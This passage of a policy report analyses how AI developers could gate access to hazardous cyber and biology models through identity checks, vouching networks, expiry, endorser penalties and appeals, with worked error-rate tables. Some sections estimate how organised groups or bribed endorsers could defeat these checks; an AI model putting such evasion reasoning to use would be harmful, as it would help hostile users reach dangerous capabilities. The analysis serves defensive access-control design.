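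The lists also had a field for the reason, but authorities left it empty for the vast majority of revocations. One authority's list contained more than 290,000 revocations of free certificates. The authority charged customers $24.90 to revoke an expiring certificate before it would issue another for the same site, so many of those revocations presumably had nothing to do with theft. A vouching network should require endorsers to give a reason when they withdraw, because it should respond very differently to "we no longer work together" than to "I think I was deceived."

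### Expiry instead of revocation

Browsers have changed since those tests, but the industry still doesn't trust revocation to work on its own. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, passed *Ballot SC081v3* by 29 votes to none, with five abstentions. The ballot reduces the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47 in stages. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 on 15 March 2029.

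The argument for the change is that a certificate becomes less reliable with age, because it records what was true on the day the authority issued it. Revocation requires several parties to act promptly, and the CA/Browser Forum concedes that they often don't, even where its own rules set a deadline. A certificate expires without anyone having to notice a problem. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for an average of 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the new one.

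Vouches can expire too, as certifications in the Ğ1 do after two years, but 47 days would be too short. A web server can renew its certificate automatically by proving that it still controls the site's address, whereas an endorser has to think about a colleague to renew a vouch properly. An endorser responsible for six people would face about 47 renewals a year and would soon approve them all without reading. One renewal a year, with a question about when the endorser last worked with the person, would probably produce better answers.

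A developer can still use short time limits for anything a computer can check. For example, it could confirm every week or two that a member's work email address is still active, without bothering the endorser. It would then notice a member's departure from the university long before the vouch expired.

### What a hosted model makes easier

A developer that runs a model on its own servers avoids most of the web's difficulties with revocation. Every request goes through those servers, so the developer can stop serving someone by changing its own records, without relying on millions of browsers to look up a revocation. OpenAI tells administrators that changes to Daybreak settings can take 10 to 15 minutes to take effect.

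A developer can also withdraw a hosted model from everyone. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after announcing them, after the US government ordered it to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic couldn't have taken the models back if it had let customers download them.

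The advantage shrinks when several companies accept the same credential, because each must learn when it is revoked and decide what to do if it can't get the latest revocation list. Chew's KYR-Bio prototype refuses the request in that case. Most browsers did the opposite, but refusing is safer for hazardous capabilities.

Stored requests also make re-checking more informative. After exposing Karl, the developer could review what the other 30 had asked the model to do, starting with anyone whose work resembled his. This isn't possible for every member. Anthropic lets some organisations with an exemption use its security programme without retaining their data, which would leave little to review.

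Cutting off a member's access doesn't take back the answers they already have. If Karl got what he needed on his second day and the developer exposed him on his ninetieth, the developer could deny him further help, but he would still have the answers and might have passed them on. In computer security, the developer might at least see from its records which flaw a hostile member was exploiting and warn the people who could fix it. Biological vulnerabilities can seldom be fixed that quickly. As the harm a single answer can do increases, the developer gains less from fast revocation and depends more on admitting the right people.

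### Fining the people who vouched

Endorsers may choose more carefully if they are penalised for mistakes. *Sybil-Resilient, Egalitarian and Just Digital Currency* (Gurin-Schleifer, Poupko and colleagues, 2020) describes a penalty for a currency that, like the Ğ1, gives every member new money at a steady rate. When the community votes that an account is false, the members who exchanged vouches with it must pay a fine of twice the amount it created. The system destroys half of the fine to cancel the false money and keeps the other half as a tax, which could fund rewards for people who expose false accounts.

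For example, if a false account has created 100 coins and has four neighbours, they owe twice that amount between them, or 50 coins each. If one of the four later turns out to be false too, and has created 150 coins and paid none of its fine, its remaining neighbours owe twice 150 plus the unpaid 50, or 350 coins between them. Unpaid fines are passed on in this way until they reach real people.

In a simulation with 100 real members and 20 false ones, the fines worked as intended. After 500 rounds, the coins in circulation and the tax came to 50,000, the amount the real members alone should have created. When attackers replaced every exposed account with a new one, the surplus of false money levelled off at about 2,000 coins. Some debts disappeared when real members died or left, but the tax covered these losses as long as real members left no faster than the community exposed false accounts.

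The simulations assume that the community can recognise a false account, which is the hardest part for an AI developer. The model also assumes that honest members never have ties to false accounts, so it treats anyone who does as corrupt and would penalise a confused member as heavily as an accomplice. The currency can undo the damage by destroying coins, but no fine on Karl's endorsers would undo an attack, so penalties in a vouching network for hazardous models can work only by deterrence.

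They could also make endorsers keep quiet about their doubts. Gurin-Schleifer and colleagues don't address this, and no study seems to measure it. The South African loan experiment found that a stake changes how referrers behave, but didn't test whether they hide bad news.

Penalizing endorsers for bad vouches can give them an incentive to stay silent about their doubts. Suppose Lin thinks there is a 10% chance that someone she vouched for is hostile. If he is, the developer is certain to discover it with her report and has a 50% chance of discovering it without one. Lin loses her own access for a year if the developer exposes him. Her chance of that penalty is therefore 5% if she stays silent and 10% if she reports him. If the developer spares endorsers who report a problem before it has noticed one, reporting him reduces her risk to zero.

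A full cascade also discourages people from reporting the person who vouched for them. The six people Karl vouched for may know him better than anyone else in the network, but they would lose their own access if they exposed him.

A refined version of the currency scheme offers a partial answer by charging each false coin to the people who were the account's neighbours when it created that coin. An endorser who withdraws therefore owes nothing for coins created later. Suppose two people vouch for a false account that creates one coin per round. One withdraws after 30 rounds, and the account survives for another 70. The endorser who withdrew owes 30 coins, and the other owes 170.

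Sparing endorsers who withdraw a vouch early rewards them for acting promptly, but they could withdraw without telling anyone why. A developer should therefore spare only those who explain their concern. An endorser who is an accomplice could exploit this rule by reporting the user after the user has got what he wanted, so the developer should still investigate the endorser and be much less forgiving the second time.

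### OpenAI's withdrawals in August 2026

Sometimes the developer removes access by mistake. Around 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's identity check found that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. Several described the problem in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. One had completed the check on 11 August, and another had used the access for more than a month. They had received no warning, and the application page showed the option to start verification as if they had never passed.

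OpenAI later replied in the discussion that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", and that it had emailed them instructions for verifying again. Some people couldn't start the new check, and others failed it. At least one person failed three times and then couldn't try again. The user who'd had access for more than a month also failed, and reported that support staff couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

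People who verified again without trouble had little reason to post, so we can't tell from the discussion how common these failures were or how many were mistaken. OpenAI has accepted that the original loss of access was its error, but that doesn't explain why users failed the second check.

Warning a member suspected of misuse in advance would be unwise, because they could spend the remaining hours collecting exploits. But a developer can send the explanation at the moment it cuts off access, and in August the explanation came later than that. OpenAI now tells people to look in their revocation notice for the requirement they no longer meet. If the problem is their payment plan or security settings, they can correct it and reapply. People who fail the identity check have much less information to act on.

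Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether to remove a member who seems to have violated its policies, and its programme rules do not describe a way to appeal.

Appeals would matter more in a vouching network, because one wrong decision could spread. If the developer had misread Karl's requests and he was really designing a vaccine, 31 researchers would have lost access in a full cascade. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear his appeal within a fixed time. If he won, the developer should automatically restore access for the other 30 instead of making them apply again. If developers shared exclusion lists, as Feldman and colleagues propose, the correction would also have to reach every company that had acted on the mistake.

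Karl's endorsers could help with the appeal by explaining what he was working on and why it required those requests. But if they would be punished for vouching for an attacker, they would have a reason to defend him whether or not he was innocent. The reviewer should therefore ask them for laboratory records and project plans as well as their opinion of him.

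## A worked comparison of identity checks and vouching

Nobody has published how often identity checks or vouches let attackers through, so any comparison has to start from assumed rates. It is mainly useful for finding which assumptions change the answer. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a restricted model, and ten are hostile. These figures come from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which considered lie-detector screening of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

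| Assumption | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hostile applicant passes the identity check | *p* | 30% |
| Chance that a hostile applicant gets a vouch | *q* | 20% |
| Chance that a legitimate applicant passes the identity check | *r* | 90% |
| Chance that a legitimate applicant gets a vouch | *s* | 70% |

The 30% is fairly high because it includes insiders, whose documents are genuine. The 20% is the least certain figure, since the experiments on referrals measured unpaid loans and puzzle scores, not hostile intent. If passing one check has no bearing on passing the other, the four possible rules give these results:

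| Rule | Hostile applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check alone | 10*p* = 3.0 | 9,990(1 − *r*) = 999 |
| Vouching alone | 10*q* = 2.0 | 9,990(1 − *s*) = 2,997 |
| Either one | 10(*p* + *q* − *pq*) = 4.4 | 9,990(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) = 300 |
| Both | 10*pq* = 0.6 | 9,990(1 − *rs*) = 3,696 |

Adding vouching to an existing identity check keeps out another 2.4 attackers and refuses another 2,697 legitimate applicants, or about 1,124 legitimate applicants for each attacker stopped. The ratio is so high mostly because attackers are rare. The National Research Council found that rarity matters far more than the accuracy of the test. In its example, a lie detector more accurate than the Council thought realistic would still wrongly flag about 200 loyal employees for every spy it caught.

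When a developer requires both checks, 99.7% of the people it refuses are legitimate. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against the person refused, which is a reason to doubt Feldman and colleagues' view that a university's refusal to sponsor someone is a useful signal of risk.

The figure of 300 refusals under the "either" rule is probably too low, because people with unusual papers or obscure employers may also know fewer members. If nobody who failed the identity check could find an endorser, the figure would be 999, and accepting vouches as an alternative would help no one.

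### When one group defeats both checks

Multiplying 30% by 20% is correct only if attackers who fool the identity check are no more likely than other attackers to get a vouch. Suppose instead that two of the ten hostile applicants work for an organised group with a registered company, genuine passports and members already in the network. Both pass the identity check and get a vouch. Of the other eight, one passes the identity check on average and none gets a vouch.

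One check alone still admits three hostile applicants, and the other still admits two. But requiring both now admits two instead of 0.6, and accepting either admits three instead of 4.4. In general, if *j* is the chance that a hostile applicant passes both checks, requiring both admits 10*j* and accepting either admits 10(*p* + *q* − *j*).

Adding vouching to the identity check now stops only one more attacker and still causes 2,697 refusals. Adding the identity check to vouching stops no additional attackers, because every attacker with a vouch also has a passport. Checking passports would still help deter misuse.

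A case from September 2026 suggests how this could happen in biology. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. The people in its five case studies were working scientists who had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) reports that some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions.

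A strict identity check might have stopped these users because of their location. But working scientists usually have real employers, and colleagues who know their work. If a whole laboratory were working on a hostile project, its members could pass the identity check and vouch for one another. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the scientists intended harm, even after seeing what they asked the model to do. A developer might therefore be unable to say how many of its 10,000 applicants were hostile, even years later.

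### Longer chains

In the basic calculation, the developer trusts every endorser, but in a longer chain it relies on earlier members to have chosen good endorsers. If each vouch is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* vouches in a chain are right is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

A wrong link early in the chain gives an unsuitable person the power to vouch, and in the worst case the endorser at the end will vouch for anyone. The 20% assumption covers mistakes by a sound final endorser, so a hostile applicant's worst-case chance of getting a vouch is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

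| Vouches in the chain | Chance that all are right | Hostile applicants admitted by vouching alone | Hostile applicants admitted when both checks are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 90% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 86% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 81% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 77% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 60% | 5.0 | 1.5 |

In chains of four or more vouches, vouching alone admits more attackers than the identity check. The worst case is pessimistic, because many wrong links would be careless people who still refuse some attackers. But even half the effect would be a good reason to keep chains short.

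Using several separate chains can make up for the lower reliability of long chains. Levien and Aiken use the formula 1 − (1 − *c*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup> for the chance that at least one of *k* separate chains has every link correct, where *c* is the reliability of each link and *n* is the number of links in each chain. If each link is 95% reliable, two separate chains of five vouches reach 94.9%, almost the same as one direct vouch. This works only if the chains fail independently, and two chains that run through the same circle of friends may fail together.

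### More endorsers

Requiring more endorsers makes hostile applicants much less likely to get in if endorsers make mistakes independently. If each endorser has a 20% chance of vouching for a hostile applicant, the chance that two do is 4%, and the chance that three do is 0.8%. But requiring more endorsers also makes it harder for legitimate applicants to get in. The next table assumes that 70% of them can find one endorser, 60% can find two and 50% can find three.

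| Endorsers required | Hostile applicants admitted if endorsers err independently | Hostile applicants admitted if two belong to a group with three members inside | Legitimate applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2,997 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 3,996 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2 | 4,995 |

Against the organised group, the extra endorsers achieve nothing, and the developer refuses 1,998 more legitimate researchers.

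An attacker who controls no members can try to bribe or deceive some, and will choose the cheapest group that satisfies the rule. Suppose a typical member would cost $1 million to win over, but three people in one laboratory would each cost $10,000. Defeating a rule that requires three endorsers would then cost $30,000, however honest everyone else is. If the head of the laboratory can tell the other two to sign, the attacker may need to win over only the head, for $10,000.

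Now suppose the developer requires endorsers from three separate institutions, and the cheapest members at the other two cost $50,000 and $90,000. The attacker's total cost rises fivefold to $150,000, even though the number of endorsers stays the same. The requirement will also exclude some honest applicants who know members at only one institution.

### Three access tiers

The best rule depends on how many false refusals a developer would accept to prevent one false admission. If that number is *w*, a rule's total error, measured in false refusals, is *w* times the number of hostile applicants it admits plus the number of legitimate applicants it refuses.

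With the original assumptions, accepting either check is best when *w* is below about 500. The identity check alone is best between 500 and 1,124, and requiring both is best above that. Vouching alone is never best.

The next table assumes a *w* of 100 for defensive security work, 2,000 for offensive security testing and one million for the most hazardous biology. The National Research Council advised against putting much trust in such sums, because people disagree about the values involved and have no common scale for them. Because these weights are debatable, the points at which the best rule changes matter more than the totals.

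| Tier and type of failure | Identity check alone | Vouching alone | Either one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, checks fail independently | 1,299 | 3,197 | **740** | 3,756 |
| Defensive work, one group defeats both | 1,299 | 3,197 | **600** | 3,896 |
| Offensive testing, checks fail independently | 6,999 | 6,997 | 9,100 | **4,896** |
| Offensive testing, one group defeats both | 6,999 | 6,997 | **6,300** | 7,696 |
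| Hazardous biology, checks fail independently | 3.00 million | 2.00 million | 4.40 million | **0.60 million** |
| Hazardous biology, one group defeats both | 3.00 million | **2.00 million** | 3.00 million | 2.00 million |

For ordinary defensive work, accepting either check does better, because an attacker gains little from this tier and a hospital's security team loses a lot if the developer turns it away. The rule would also be fairly easy to run, since only the 1,006 applicants who fail the identity check would need an endorser. If *w* rose above 500, the developer should return to requiring the identity check. That could happen if newer models made the defensive tier much more useful to attackers.

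Requiring both checks is best for offensive testing if the checks fail independently, but worst if one organised group defeats both. The ranking changes when *j* reaches about 16.5%, which is between one and two of the ten hostile applicants. The number of attackers also matters. If only one applicant in 10,000 were hostile, accepting either check would cost about 1,180 and requiring both would cost about 3,820.

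A developer could still open this tier to individuals, whom Anthropic and OpenAI now generally exclude, by requiring both an identity check and vouching. An independent researcher with a verified passport and two good endorsers could then get access, and nobody who qualifies through a company today would need to lose it. This rule should be compared with the present ban on individuals, which already wrongly refuses every independent researcher.

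Both checks are worth requiring for the most hazardous biology, but they aren't enough, because an average of 0.6 hostile admissions means about a 46% chance of at least one. When one group defeats both checks, vouching alone appears slightly better because it refuses 699 fewer researchers, but having a verified name for each user is worth far more than avoiding those refusals.

The developer can reduce the danger much further by letting fewer people apply. If only 200 scientists with a specific need could apply, and the same share were hostile, the chance of admitting an attacker would be about 1.2% if failures were independent and about 4% with the organised group. OpenAI already does this in one programme. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, only select institutions with service agreements can get its less restricted services, and OpenAI considers their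 biosafety and security controls.

Better filters can reduce the number of people who need special access. Anthropic found in August 2026 that an update to Fable 5 cut the number of biology requests it passed to an older model by about 85%. A student who can get an ordinary question answered loses little by being outside the restricted tier.

The biology answer would reverse if false refusals were much more harmful than assumed. At a *w* of 1,000, the identity check alone would be best. That value is implausible for a model that could help somebody design a pandemic virus, but it might be right for a less hazardous biology tier during an outbreak, when refusing a vaccine team could lead to deaths.

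### Design choices that follow from the numbers

Every vouch should name a verified endorser and a verified applicant. Without identity checks on applicants, an attacker could apply under several names. If each of five names has an independent 20% chance of getting a vouch, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. The lowest tier could make an exception for an applicant whose documents fail the check, since the endorser's verified identity would still give investigators a lead, but that applicant shouldn't be able to vouch for others.

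The developer also needs to know that each vouch came from the endorser. Members could confirm their vouches with a physical security key, so that a thief couldn't vouch with a stolen password alone. OpenAI has required individuals in its security programme to use such keys since September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

A vouch should cover only the person it names, not that person's customers. Anthropic requires separate approval before members of its security programme use their access to serve clients, and doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. A similar rule for biology would address platforms through which many scientists share one account.

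Endorsers should come from separate institutions and shouldn't see one another's answers before giving their own. The National Research Council warned that examiners who see earlier verdicts will agree more often but probably reach less accurate decisions. Requiring two endorsers seems a sensible start for offensive testing, because a third would stop only another 0.32 attackers, even if errors were independent, and would exclude another 999 legitimate researchers.

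A cap on how many people each member can vouch for limits how many attackers a hostile member can bring in. If one vouch is enough for admission, the two attackers admitted by vouching alone could bring in 20 more by vouching for ten each. With a cap of two, they could bring in four. Those newcomers could then vouch for others, so the developer should also limit chains to two or three vouches and make new members wait before they can vouch.

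Vouches should expire because honest members can turn hostile. Requiring both checks admits about 6,294 legitimate applicants. If one in 10,000 of them turned hostile each year, that would add about 0.6 attackers a year, as many as the developer admitted by mistake at the start. Annual renewal would give endorsers a chance to raise concerns without forcing the developer to remove everyone further down the chain.

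Endorsers will miss some of these changes, so the developer must also monitor how members use the model, as *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes for security researchers. The identity check admits three attackers. Monitoring that stopped half of them before they did harm would leave 1.5, whereas adding vouching leaves two when one group defeats both checks.

Monitoring also makes errors. If it flagged 1% of the 8,991 legitimate members admitted by the identity check, staff would have to review about 90 harmless people. The National Research Council worried that agencies would relax other precautions for employees who passed a lie-detector test. A developer that monitored people less because they had good vouches could lose more safety than vouching had added.

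### Who should hold the record of vouches

The calculation leaves out the harm that a leaked record of vouches could do. In Levien and Aiken's attack, the attacker finds a member whom most others accept and then targets that member's endorsers. To do this, the attacker needs to see who vouches for whom. Otherwise the attacker has to guess, and attacking members at random is never more effective than choosing targets.

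Suppose that ten of a network's 500 members would vouch for almost anyone, and the rule requires three endorsers. An attacker who approached members at random would need an average of about 137 attempts to find three of the ten, and each failed attempt could lead to a report. With a stolen record of past vouches, the attacker might need only a few attempts, because people who had often vouched for new acquaintances would stand out even though the record wouldn't label the ten. The record would also show whom to threaten or hack to reach the most hazardous models.

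For a small trial, the developer could hold the record itself and limit access to a few staff who don't handle applications. For a larger network that several developers use, an independent organisation would be better. It could run the trust metric and tell each developer only whether a person qualified, for which tier and until when. The developers would keep the logs of what members asked their models, so that one theft wouldn't reveal both members' relationships and their research.

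In biology, this organisation could be one of the hosting platforms that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework recommends, which would verify users by transparent and consistent criteria. It would need strong safeguards against misuse by its own staff. OpenAI asks organisations in its biology programme to divide duties among people with special privileges, and the holder of the record should do at least as much. A national government would be a poor choice to hold the record alone, because foreign scientists might reasonably fear that its intelligence services would use it to recruit them.

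Members should be able to see the vouches they have given and received, but not the rest of the network. Outside auditors could rerun the trust metric on the organisation's own computers and publish error rates without taking a copy of the names. The organisation should delete expired vouches after a fixed period, long enough to investigate misuse but short enough that stolen records would not reveal ten years of scientists' relationships.
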